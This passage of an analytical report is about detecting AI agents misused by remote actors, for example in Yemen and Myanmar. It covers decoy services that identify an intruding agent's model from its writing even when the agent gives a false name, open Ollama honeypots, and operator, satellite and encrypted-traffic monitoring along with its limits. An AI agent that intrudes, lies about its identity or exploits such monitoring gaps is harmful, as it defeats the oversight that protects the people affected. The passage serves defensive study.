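Pasquini and colleagues developed decoys that identify an AI intruder's model without relying on hidden instructions. Their fake service offers something an intruder would want, such as a set of passwords, but first requires the intruder to name its model and write a short text with each request. Models differ in vocabulary and in how they organise a text, so the researchers compared the texts with samples from known models. They picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing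 still contained useful evidence of the real model.

This is far more specific than anything in traffic data, but it only works if an agent visits the decoy. A decoy would never have detected the missile engineers in Yemen if all they did was write software. Identifying a model also doesn't reveal which country its user is in, because the address that connects to the decoy belongs to whatever machine the agent was working from.

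*OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoy servers, placed in a German data centre and on a university network, that appeared to run Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models on one's own hardware. Over 84 days they drew 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses, or almost 900 a day for each server. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on similar decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Judging by these decoys, attackers would probably find an AI server left open to the internet in Khartoum within a day or so, as would companies such as Censys that scan the whole internet. Those companies would not list a server that ignores connections from unknown addresses.

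### Records that operators and satellite companies hold

A network operator can examine one customer at a time, which avoids most of the problems with national totals. Its equipment normally records how much data each line carries and can show which addresses the line exchanges data with. A line that sends data to an AI company day and night would look unusual next to a household's, but it might belong to a software firm or a hospital. Thai investigators traced illegal cables into Myanmar after noticing surges in internet use.

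Comparing AI traffic only with other AI traffic would also make a large operation much easier to see. Ten thousand agents writing constantly would produce 86 billion tokens a day. If an ordinary chatbot user receives 5,000 tokens a day, that is as much as 17 million users receive, and Yemen has only about 10.5 million internet users. A network operator could look for this in its records of connections to the big AI services.

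Encryption would hide less from a network operator than from the observatories. *NetEcho* found that encrypted AI conversations keep recognisable patterns in their packet sizes because the reply arrives a few tokens at a time. An operator might therefore distinguish a model's reply from a film without decrypting either, but it would learn very little about whether anyone had approved the work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that even on a programmer's own machine, behaviour alone cannot distinguish an AI agent from ordinary software.

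Satellite companies hold similar information for places that local operators do not reach. Internet Society reports that Starlink disabled its service for users in Uganda on 1 January 2026 at the regulator's request. SpaceX had switched off terminals near Myanmar's scam compounds in October 2025. The company can evidently select terminals by country and, at least roughly, by site. It presumably records how much data each terminal carries, which could reveal one that is busy around the clock.

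Such a search would also expose many other users with busy connections, such as clinics, aid agencies and journalists. The authorities that control the operators in Myanmar and Yemen have their own reasons to look for these users.

The network operator may also be on the same side as the people under investigation. If The New York Times is right about the missile developers, they belonged to the Houthi movement, which controls YemenNet. The Houthis would hold any records of the developers' traffic on that network, and outsiders had to rely on what Anthropic found in accounts on its own service and chose to share.
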